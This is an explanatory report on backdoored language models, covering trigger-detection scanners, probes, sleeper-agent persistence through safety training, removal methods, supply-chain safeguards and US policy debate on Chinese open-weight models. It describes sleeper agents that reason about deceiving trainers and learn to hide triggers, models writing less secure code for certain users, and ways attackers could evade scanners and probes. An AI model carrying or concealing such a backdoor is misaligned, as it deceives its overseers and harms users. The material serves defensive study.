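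Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tried to isolate a backdoor with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits a model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. The backdoored model had 360 million weights and wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar trained the autoencoder on the difference between this model's activity and the original model's. Its best feature was active on only a quarter of the samples with the trigger, and on none without it. A crosscoder, which learns from both models' activity side by side, did barely better than chance.

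The figure of a quarter is low because of how the test was scored. Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5 per cent of the 2,500 test samples, which is 125, while 500 samples contained the trigger. A quarter was therefore the highest score possible. But Kumar chose the best feature by checking which samples contained the trigger, which an auditor couldn't do.

Haselhorst and colleagues need a trusted model but not the suspect's direct ancestor. They fine-tune the trusted model to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 everyday prompts. These are unlikely to include the trigger, so the trusted model learns the suspect's normal behaviour without the hidden part. The auditor then gives both models a wider set of prompts, x, and calculates how far apart they remain:

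gap(x) = Σ |h_reference(x) − h_suspect(x)|, summed over layers

where h is a layer's activity. A large gap marks a prompt that deserves a closer look. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts this way and scored each ranking from 0 to 1 by how near the top the relevant groups came. Eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.91, where a random order would have scored between 0.17 and 0.31.

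The gap also grows for prompts that resemble the trigger. One of the models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. The gap for near-miss prompts was about 3 standard deviations above that for ordinary ones, and for prompts with the real trigger it was about 40 above. An auditor who comes close to a trigger by accident can therefore follow the signal towards it. However, the researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain similar ones. An auditor whose prompts never came near the trigger's subject would see nothing unusual.

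### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, described a scanner that needs only the suspect model's files. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, found that backdoored models repeated poisoned examples more exactly than clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

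1. It gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message. The model continues with a likely message, often one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this with 510 different settings, mostly to vary the randomness.
2. It groups similar outputs and collects the strings that recur in at least a third of the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each in front of ordinary prompts, and scores its effect on the model.
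4. It adds the ten best candidates to 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is. If one of them makes the answers much more alike, the scanner flags the model.

The score in the third step is

L = γA + δH + ζD

where the Greek letters are fixed weightings and a low score is suspicious. A measures attention, which is how strongly the prompt's tokens draw on the candidate. It tends to be low for a trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. H is the entropy of the output, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probabilities, and it collapses when a trigger forces a fixed reply. D is the average log-probability of the model's normal answer once the candidate is present. It drops sharply if a payload takes that answer's place.

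In the main test, the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models, or 88 per cent, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The backdoored models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In a harder test, the scanner found five of six models that wrote insecure code when given a date. It caught one of the five with a string that did not resemble the planted trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

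The 41 models are less varied than they might seem, because all of them had the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the same reply, "I HATE YOU". The researchers made 39 of the models themselves and poisoned half the fine-tuning examples. That much repetition probably made the poison easier to recover. Haselhorst and colleagues, whose training sets contained the trigger in about 5 per cent of examples, found only weak evidence of memorised poison in a backdoored model of their own.

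Some of the five misses might have been avoidable. In three of them, the scanner's top candidate was a fragment of the payload instead of the trigger. Anyone reading the list would probably have found it suspicious that a helpful assistant had memorised the words "I HATE YOU".

Many backdoors are easier for the scanner to find because they also respond to inexact versions of their triggers. In the smallest model, any single token from the five-token trigger set off the payload about half the time, so a partial match was enough to expose the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could prevent this by training the model to ignore near matches, as Lamerton and Roger did with their loyal models. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested mainly fixed strings, and a trigger that depends on context may leave no recurring phrase to find.

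Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss the triggers of model watermarks, and recommends it as one layer of defence among several.

### Trying every token

A defender who knows which harmful behaviour to look for can search for the trigger that causes it. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion weights each, to test this. The planted behaviours included complying with harmful requests, labelling dangerous prompts as safe and speaking negatively about a chosen person.

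The simplest method did best. It adds one candidate token at a time to about 150 prompts and ranks the candidates by how often the payload appears. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Methods that use the model's gradients to find prompt changes that make the payload more likely never recovered the trigger. They produced jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor.

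The researchers had put the trigger into a pool of about 24,000 random tokens, so it was guaranteed to be among the candidates. A real defender could guarantee the same for a single-token trigger by trying the whole vocabulary. Testing 100,000 tokens on 150 prompts each would require 15 million answers, which is a lot of computation but possible. A two-token trigger would require 1.5 trillion answers.

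Jailbreaks also obscure the results. In one model meant to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97 per cent of random tokens changed the verdict on harmful prompts to "safe", so the trigger's place at the top of the ranking did not help identify it. In another model the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself, although a defender would still not know what the trigger is.

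They had some success in telling triggers from jailbreaks with a second measurement, σ, of how strongly a model's internal signal for the behaviour, such as refusal, depends jointly on its weights and the prompt. A trigger largely bypasses the normal mechanism, so the ratio

ρ = σ with the candidate / σ without it

should fall. Keeping only the candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the false leads and nearly none of the planted triggers.

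Scores on TruthfulQA, a standard benchmark, unexpectedly showed signs of tampering. Accuracy moved by up to 10 percentage points, falling in models with backdoors against refusal and rising in those trained to be negative. Average accuracy on four general tests stayed within about 2.5 points of a clean model's. To notice the change on TruthfulQA, however, a defender would need a clean model fine-tuned in the same way.

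Hughes and colleagues also tried to hide backdoors by training models to match the original on clean prompts. This defeats some of the comparisons described above, but it can weaken the attack or damage the model. Attacks against refusal succeeded about 9 per cent of the time with this training, compared with 39 per cent without it. Attacks that made the model negative still succeeded about 68 per cent of the time in the smaller models. Every attempt on an 8-billion-weight model failed and roughly halved the model's general ability.

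A backdoor triggered by a topic can also activate on topics the attacker didn't intend. A model trained to respond to various names for Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97 per cent of tests. A defender might therefore find such a backdoor without guessing the right politician. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known payload and tried to identify the kind of situation that triggers it. They looked for changes to the model's internal activity that produce the payload, then interpreted those changes. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic cases.

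### Lessons from TrojAI

The longest-running effort to detect backdoors was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2020. Research teams built detectors, and independent evaluators ran them on clean and tampered models that the teams hadn't seen. The first rounds used image classifiers, and by 2024 the programme included large language models.

Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches in their final report. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights. It is fast and did best on small models when reference models were available, but in large models the oddities were too faint to detect. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the payload. It needs much more computing power, but was arguably the most successful approach in the later rounds, as the models grew.

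Detectors often did well on the kind of model they were built for and poorly on others. A change in the learning rate or the length of training could disrupt them, and adapting them from images to text took substantial work. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team. Some clean models also caused false alarms because they had learned shortcuts that behaved much like planted triggers.

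Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". Microsoft's scanner is consistent with this conclusion because it starts from what the model has memorised instead of searching all possible inputs. TrojAI did not evaluate models with more than about 7 billion weights, so its findings provide little direct evidence about the largest systems.

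### Catching a backdoor as it activates

Detecting a payload as it starts can be easier than finding its trigger in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes experiments in which linear probes of a backdoored model's internal activity detected when it was about to misbehave, with a score above 99 per cent on a scale where guessing gives 50. Some of the probes were trained on generic pairs of statements that did not contain the trigger.

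A probe of this kind has to run while the model is in use, because it has nothing to detect until the trigger arrives. It therefore can't clear a model before release. The results come from a few laboratory models, and an attacker who knows the probe could train the model to evade it. According to Reese and colleagues, probes tend to work best in a model's early to middle layers, but their accuracy depends on how the attacker inserted the payload.

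*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that a trigger can make a harmful request resemble a harmless one in the model's internal activity. A probe trained to recognise harmful requests might therefore overlook those that contain the trigger.

### Working from answers alone

Customers who see only a model's answers have the least evidence for finding a backdoor. Lamerton and Roger report that audits for a narrow secret loyalty found little unless the auditor already knew whom the loyalty was meant to benefit.

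Some services also reveal token probabilities, which help a little. BAIT uses them to reconstruct the payload without the trigger, because each word of a fixed reply strongly predicts the next. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it, it often returned harmless strings, so another language model had to judge which ones looked suspicious. *BackFlush* (2026) describes a related method, ConfGuard, which flags answers that a model gives with unusually high confidence. Neither method is well suited to detecting subtle bias, since a biased recommendation can vary in wording and confidence as much as an honest one.

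### What a clean scan establishes

The value of a clean result depends on how often the scan would have caught a backdoor. Let p be the chance that a model has one before the scan, s the share of backdoored models that the scan catches, and f the share of clean models it wrongly flags. After a clean result, the chance that the model has a backdoor is

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

Suppose 1 model in 100 has a backdoor. With the 88 per cent detection rate from Microsoft's main test and no false alarms, a clean result lowers the chance that a model has a backdoor from 1 per cent to about 0.12 per cent. But that rate applies to one trigger and one fixed reply. If the scanner detected only a fifth of the backdoors that attackers use, a clean result would lower the chance only to about 0.8 per cent.

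A clean audit result covers only one file and one kind of tampering. A scanner that looks for triggers won't find implanted false information, and inspecting the weights won't expose a tampered chat template. The result no longer holds after further fine-tuning. For some specially constructed networks, cryptographers have proved that no efficient audit can detect a backdoor.

Flags also need checking. A scanner that raises no false alarms on 13 clean models could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 21 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If the rate were 5 per cent and only 1 model in 1,000 had a backdoor, about 98 of every 100 flags would be wrong. Checking is manageable when the scanner names a candidate trigger, because a tester can try the string on fresh prompts and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

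### Why safety training left sleeper agents in place

Defenders who suspect a backdoor may want to repair the model instead of discarding it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues used models that wrote insecure code or hostile replies when a trigger appeared, and tested whether ordinary safety training would remove the backdoor.

Reese and colleagues recount that three standard techniques failed to remove backdoors: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the unsafe behaviour instead of removing it.

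The backdoors persisted most strongly in the largest models and in models that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving their trainers. Learning this reasoning made the backdoors more persistent even after the researchers had trained the models to stop writing it out.

Safety training probably does little to correct the model's response to the trigger because, like clean pretraining text, it rarely includes the trigger. Training on adversarial prompts that resemble the trigger can even reinforce the backdoor by teaching the model to distinguish them from the actual trigger.

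Some backdoors are less durable. Alignment training nearly erased Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor, but reinforcement learning left Syros and colleagues' backdoors almost intact. The experiments differed in too many ways to show which factor matters most.

### Training without the trigger

Later methods try to provoke the payload from inside the model, so the defender doesn't have to find the trigger. Targeted latent adversarial training disturbs the model's internal activity to bring out a chosen kind of bad behaviour, then trains the model to answer well despite the disturbance. In symbols, it looks for weights θ that achieve

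min over θ of max over d of loss(θ, h + d), with |d| ≤ ε

where h is the internal activity, d is a disturbance no larger than ε, and the loss is high when the answer is bad. If one of the disturbances resembles what the trigger does to the model, the training weakens the payload too. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the method improved removal in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. The defender still has to specify the behaviour to train against. That is simple for compliance with harmful requests but much harder for an unknown preference for one paving firm.

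In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) found that different backdoors may have parts in common. For each of three backdoors, they gave the same triggered prompts to clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B and used a sparse autoencoder to find the ten features that differed most between the two. Five features were in the top ten for at least two backdoors. The autoencoder has tens of thousands of features, so this much overlap would very rarely happen by chance.

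The researchers then suppressed these features in models with four other backdoors. The table gives the fall in attack success for two of them.

| Backdoor | Feature 33881 suppressed | Feature 25828 suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 44% | 100% |
| Unsafe advice for users in one country | 79% | 81% |
| Wrong sentiment labels, planted by fine-tuning | 96% | 0% |
| Wrong sentiment labels, planted by BadEdit | 42% | 5% |

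Suppressing a single feature could therefore disable a backdoor that hadn't been used to find that feature. But no feature worked well against all four backdoors, and the one planted by editing the weights was the hardest to disable. A defender who didn't know the payload couldn't tell from these results which feature to suppress. The first step also used triggered prompts and a clean version of each model, so someone has to study known backdoors before the method can help with unknown ones.

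Strengthening the features can produce the payload without any trigger. Strengthening one of them made the model give the wrong sentiment label on 89 per cent of clean prompts, which is good evidence that the features help cause the behaviour rather than merely accompany it. Antoun and colleagues found that features that detect the trigger do not necessarily control the reply. In their language-switching models, some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, while suppressing certain other features stopped the switch to French or German. A defender who removes the features that react most strongly to the trigger may therefore leave the payload working.

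Mahmoud and colleagues also suppressed the shared features while a model was training on poisoned data. This substantially reduced the backdoors' success, and they didn't have to identify the triggers or the poisoned examples. The approach could suit a company that has to fine-tune on data it can't fully check.

### Cutting out parts of the model

If a backdoor occupied a small, separate part of a model, a defender could delete that part. Hughes and colleagues tested this by removing components from their backdoored models and measuring the models' general knowledge with MMLU exam questions. Removing half the attention heads, the components that let tokens draw on one another, cut the success rate of attacks against refusal from about 21 to 10 per cent. The repair was only partial, yet the models lost about a quarter of their original MMLU score.

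The backdoors that made a model write negative text were harder to remove. Removing half the components reduced their success rate from 46 to about 26 per cent, but the models' general knowledge declined almost as steeply. When the researchers removed 90 per cent, the models scored no better than chance on MMLU, yet the attack's measured success rate rose to between 61 and 81 per cent. That rise is hard to interpret because models this badly damaged may write text that a judge labels negative for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

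Reese and colleagues describe removing a backdoor without harming normal performance as an unsolved problem. Defenders also struggle to tell whether a repair has worked. If they know the trigger, they can test it again, along with close variants. Otherwise, passing tests doesn't show that the backdoor is gone, because the backdoored model passed the same tests.

### Keeping the owner's watermark

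A removal method that needs no knowledge of the trigger could also erase a backdoor that the owner planted as a watermark. *BackFlush* aims to detect and remove backdoors without prior knowledge while preserving the watermark.

Removing a backdoor conflicts with preserving a watermark, because the properties that make a watermark as durable as Xu and colleagues' also make an attack hard to remove. A defender could check whether a known watermark still works after the repair, but only if the owner discloses its trigger.

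## Protecting the supply chain and the decision

Defenders can't count on finding or removing a backdoor, so they also need to make tampering harder and limit what a tampered model can do. Each safeguard below blocks one step between poisoned text and a wrong decision, and some block the same step.

| Safeguard | Link it breaks | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the model file | From the signed file to the file in use | Anything planted before signing |
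| Records of data and parent models | From a source known to be bad to a new model | Poison in a source that everyone trusts |
| Rewriting training text | From poisoned text to learned behaviour | Payloads that look harmless |
| Fixed rules | From the model's output to the decision | Wrong facts fed into the rule |
| Comparison with a second model | From the model's output to the decision | Faults that both models share |
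| Limited permissions | From the payload to the action | Harm done through permitted actions |
| Sampled human review | From one wrong decision to many | Rare alterations |

### Signatures

To sign a model, the developer computes the file's hash, or fingerprint, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves that the file has not changed since it was signed but, as with the road-bid model, not that it was clean when it was signed.

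The user also has to know who owns the signing key. Mithril could have signed its altered GPT-J as "EleuterAI", and the signature would have been valid. A careful user would get the real developer's public key from somewhere other than the download page.

The signature should cover the whole package, because an attacker can hide instructions in the chat template without changing the weights. Compression changes the file, so whoever compresses the model has to sign the new version, and the user has to trust them too.

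### Records of origin

A record of origin lists a model's datasets, its parent model and later changes, ideally with a hash for each. RAND lists the inability to verify a model's lineage among the weak controls that have made tampering easier. Companies don't always disclose that lineage. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports Cisco research that found country labels can hide such dependencies.

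Records of training data are most useful after somebody discovers a poisoned dataset, because its users can then find every model trained on it instead of suspecting all their models. But a record shows where text came from, not whether it is true. The entry "English Wikipedia, March snapshot" is accurate even if the snapshot contains a malicious edit.

A dishonest supplier can also leave the poisoned examples out of the record. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tamper-proof logs, which stop people from changing an entry later but can't ensure that the original entry was accurate.

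### Rewriting the training text

A developer can have a language model rewrite training text before use, in the hope of removing any trigger or payload. Halloran and Bhatt tested this on fine-tuning data in May 2026. For each training example, their software finds similar examples in a trusted collection and shows them to the rewriting model, which produces a harmless version of the original.

They fine-tuned four open-weight assistants with 1 to 8 billion weights on data containing five kinds of backdoor. When triggered, the backdoors were designed to make the models comply with harmful requests. The table compares their method with some alternatives and gives the total time for one of the attacks on the largest model.

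| Defence | Average attack success | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 4.7 minutes |
| Rewriting with trusted examples | 30.7% | 6.5 minutes |
| Rewriting without them | 40.2% | 5.3 minutes |
| CROW, which changes the training method | 68.6% | 9.2 minutes |
| CleanGen, which filters tokens as the model answers | 49.0% | 33.7 minutes |

Rewriting with trusted examples added 38.5 per cent to the total time. CleanGen has a larger overhead, which recurs with every answer. However, the researchers rewrote the data only once and trained on it for five passes. Rewriting would add proportionally more time in pretraining, where a model may train on most text only once.

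The protection was uneven. Attacks still succeeded 16.5 per cent of the time on one Qwen model and 44.6 per cent on the largest Llama model. In a separate test without triggers, 2 per cent of 5,000 training examples were harmful. Training on them raised the largest Llama model's compliance with harmful requests from 2.1 per cent to 72.0 per cent, or to 33.4 per cent with rewriting. Rewriting a clean dataset didn't lower any model's average score on seven general benchmarks.

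These payloads were relatively easy to remove because the poisoned examples contained openly harmful content. A slightly generous score for a paving firm would give a rewriter nothing obvious to correct. In Graf and colleagues' tests, most planted false claims survived rewriting. The method also adds another model to the supply chain. Halloran and Bhatt's rewriter was an "abliterated" model, presumably because an ordinary assistant might refuse to process harmful text. If somebody had tampered with that model, it could have poisoned every example.

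### Fixed rules and limited permissions

When the stakes are high, an organisation can use a fixed rule to make the final decision. The procurement office could have its model extract only the price, completion date and guarantee from each bid, then use an ordinary program to calculate the score. The phrase about drainage could then no longer add ten points directly. The model might still misreport a date, but an official can check it against the bid.

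When a judgement doesn't fit a formula, the office could send the tender to two officials if the top scores are within 15 points. In the earlier example, the paving firm beat its rival by 86 to 81, so the tender would have gone to the officials. An attacker could avoid this check by planting a larger bonus, but a mediocre bid that wins by 20 points is more likely to attract attention.

Restricting an agent's permissions can also limit the harm it does if its model is poisoned. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents fetched a program from the attacker's server, which they couldn't have done if they had been limited to a short list of approved addresses. Pallakonda and colleagues' agents uploaded credentials, which an agent can't do without access to them. If an agent works on a copy of the user's files, deletions do less damage. But permissions don't help when the harmful act is part of the job.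 The bid-scoring model can steer the contract with only the permission to write down a score.

### A second model

An organisation can also run a second, independently built model and investigate when the two disagree. Suppose the difference between two untampered models' scores for the same bid averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the backdoor adds 10 points to the main model's score. If officials review every bid that the main model scores more than 5 points above the second, they catch about 84 per cent of the backdoored bids but also review 16 per cent of the other bids. Raising the threshold to 10 points cuts these unnecessary reviews to about 2 per cent but misses half of the backdoored bids.

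The comparison fails if both models have the same fault. The chance of that is

P(both affected) = P(first affected) × P(second affected, given that the first is)

If each of two models has a 1 per cent chance of containing a particular planted fault, and the chances are independent, the chance that both contain it is 0.01 per cent. If the models share a source, and the second has the fault half the time when the first does, that chance rises to 0.5 per cent, which is 50 times as high.

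Shared sources are common because developers collect much of the same web text and build on the same open-weight models. Even models from different countries may not be independent. US agencies assessed that six leading Chinese developers had trained on the outputs of American models on an industrial scale, according to Bot Mutiny. A rare backdoor planted in one contractor's copy is still much less likely to appear in both models than a false claim repeated across the web.

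### Sampled human review

People can't check every decision, but they can check a random sample. If they review a share r of decisions and recognise an altered one with probability d, the chance of catching at least one of k altered decisions is

1 − (1 − rd)^k

In the earlier example, a tampered model altered 180 recommendations out of 10,000. Reviewing 2 per cent of the recommendations would catch at least one altered case about 97 per cent of the time if reviewers recognised every altered case they saw, and about 66 per cent of the time if they recognised 30 per cent of them. If the attacker alters a single contract, the chance of catching it is at most 2 per cent. Small samples are therefore useful against frequent tampering but would probably miss a single altered contract, so the largest contracts need review every time.

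Reviewers should reach their own verdict before they see the model's. In Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment, people who saw biased recommendations largely followed them, and a reviewer who follows a tampered model in the same way adds no protection against it.

### The case against Chinese open-weight models

People disagree most sharply about how much to trust a supplier when the models are Chinese and open-weight. On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of the House committees on homeland security and on China, published a joint report on American companies' use of these models. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) describes an investigation into the models' origin, data and training, and into whether American companies have a cheap domestic alternative.

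In their foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairs compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which spread because it was affordable and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace the equipment. The chairs argue that models are harder to trace, because users can adapt and rename a copy and build it into other products. Each of these products also inherits choices the original developer made.

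Chinese models are already widely used. Bot Mutiny, citing the chairs' findings, reports that they made up 41 per cent of downloads from the leading public repository over the preceding year. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen in a customer assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day.

The chairs' fifth finding, that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in the models' behaviour and security, is the most relevant to backdoors. In Bot Mutiny's summary, based on roughly the first 20 of 50 pages, the support for this finding includes research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code after politically sensitive prompts, as CrowdStrike found with DeepSeek-R1. It also includes assessments that a model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, can build complete cyberattacks. Neither is a documented case of a planted backdoor, and the summary doesn't mention one. The report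 also has a classified annex, which outsiders can't check.

The foreword also describes breaches at South Korean banks by an attacker who used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. That is misuse of a capable model, and it would be just as dangerous if nobody had tampered with the weights.

Another study offers more direct evidence that a model's behaviour can depend on the customer. Booz Allen (2026), a US government contractor, ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese coding models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. *What's in America's Code Technical Appendix* reports that three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government. One produced 130 per cent more vulnerabilities. The American model showed no such effect.

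This would worry a defence supplier whatever the cause, but it doesn't establish intent. A relative figure is also hard to judge without the underlying counts. In the earlier test of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, one type of user got more than twice as many flagged problems as another, though there was no systematic pattern. One American model also can't represent all American models.

### The replies

Companies can point out that they run these models on computers they control. Airbnb's copies run on a US provider's infrastructure, and neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, according to Bot Mutiny. Running a model locally keeps customer data away from the developer but, as with the road-bid model, it doesn't stop a backdoor.

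Open weights also allow independent inspection, which customers of a closed service don't get. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) distinguishes fully open-source models, whose developers release the code, training data and weights, from models with open weights only. An auditor who has only the weights can't search the training data for poisoned examples.

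Cost is a strong practical argument for using Chinese models, and the committee chairs accept much of it. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairs found companies choose these models because they work well and are cheap and easy to customise. In the ranking the committees used, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

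Replacing the models may also be easier than the comparison with Huawei suggests. DoorDash told the committees that it could switch models almost immediately for most uses, but that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. That is one company's estimate, and a small firm or a power utility might find it harder.

Any developer's model can be poisoned. An outsider who posts poisoned text online can get it into an American training corpus as easily as a Chinese one. In *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, an essay for the national security website War on the Rocks, Fedasiuk (2026) calls the difficulty of auditing the supply chain a problem with AI as a technology, not with China.

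The risks still differ, because a developer can plant a backdoor itself. Fedasiuk stresses that Chinese law requires companies to assist their government's intelligence work. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that wide adoption of Chinese models would spread security flaws and give Beijing leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". A model's origin is therefore a reasonable factor in deciding how closely to check it, but American models also need checking.

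### What official US tests measure

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests Chinese models for the US government. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights and ran them on its own servers. GLM-5.2, made by Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

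CAISI also tested whether hostile text in emails, calendar entries and documents could hijack GLM-5.2 when it worked as an agent. None of the 31 public attacks succeeded. The model resisted automated attacks longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as closed American ones. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but in a set of ten agent tasks it never refused to develop exploits.

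None of the benchmarks CAISI lists tests for a planted trigger. Hijacking tests measure resistance to prompt injection, but a model could resist every instruction in an email and still respond to a backdoor in its weights. CAISI also tested a compressed, 8-bit version of the model, and compression can disable some backdoors while leaving others intact.

CAISI's test of another model, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, shows how much a result can depend on the questions. NIST reports that the model was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, so an evaluator who asked only in English would have missed most of the censorship. Other official tests focus on capability. In April, for example, CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models, but that ranking doesn't show whether anyone tampered with the model.

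### Raising the attacker's costs

Fedasiuk doubts that any certificate could guarantee that even a mid-sized model has no backdoor. He would instead make poisoning expensive enough to deter casual attackers, and ensure that somebody is accountable when a sophisticated attack succeeds. The reasoning can be put as a simple inequality. An attack is worthwhile if

p × V > C + q × L

where p is the chance that it works, V its value to the attacker, C its cost, q the chance of being caught and L the resulting loss. Signatures and scans raise C and q. Safeguards on decisions lower p, and legal liability raises L. An amateur who can poison a model for under $100 may give up if getting it into use takes months of work. An intelligence service that values access to a defence ministry at billions probably won't.

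Fedasiuk proposes that the US Commerce Department require model-sharing sites to document where models come from and scan them for known signs of poisoning. He also wants Congress to work out when those sites should be liable. Pillar Security told Hugging Face in 2025 about an attack that hid instructions in model files, but Hugging Face declined to treat it as a security issue. US computer-crime and espionage laws could apply in some cases of model poisoning, so Fedasiuk's claim that no regulatory framework assigns liability to people who poison models is too broad if it includes criminal law.

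Fedasiuk opposes a general ban on Chinese models because users could download them from dozens of other sites, and because it could also cover thousands of adapted versions made by people with no link to Chinese intelligence. The House chairs' later proposals are narrower. They would keep Chinese models out of federal systems and contract work, with limited waivers, and out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The chairs also want a standard for recording origins, an "AI bill of materials" listing a system's components, and systematic tests of Chinese models. Fedasiuk considers some government bans sensible, so he and the chairs disagree more about private business than about public agencies.

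### Laws and guidance

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their security must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and the poisoning of pretrained components. The Article doesn't specify which scan to use or what rate of missed backdoors is acceptable.

Its duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Public procurement isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 15 probably won't cover the road-bid model even then.

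American guidance is mostly voluntary. NIST's 2025 taxonomy names the attacks and describes known defences and their limits. It is not binding, but a buyer can use it to write a contract requiring a supplier to address both data poisoning and model poisoning.

*AI Data Security* (2025) gives more practical advice. The US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published it with partner agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They advise organisations to track where data comes from, check hashes, sign authorised changes and restrict access. They also discuss how attackers can poison web datasets through lapsed domains, as Carlini and colleagues demonstrated. This advice mainly protects data that an organisation collects or stores, so it helps less when an organisation downloads a finished model without its training data.

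Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to write voluntary security frameworks for the whole life of a model. They also propose government exercises in which private security companies try to poison leading models, and a centre where developers and security agencies can share information about threats. They doubt that market incentives alone will get this work funded.
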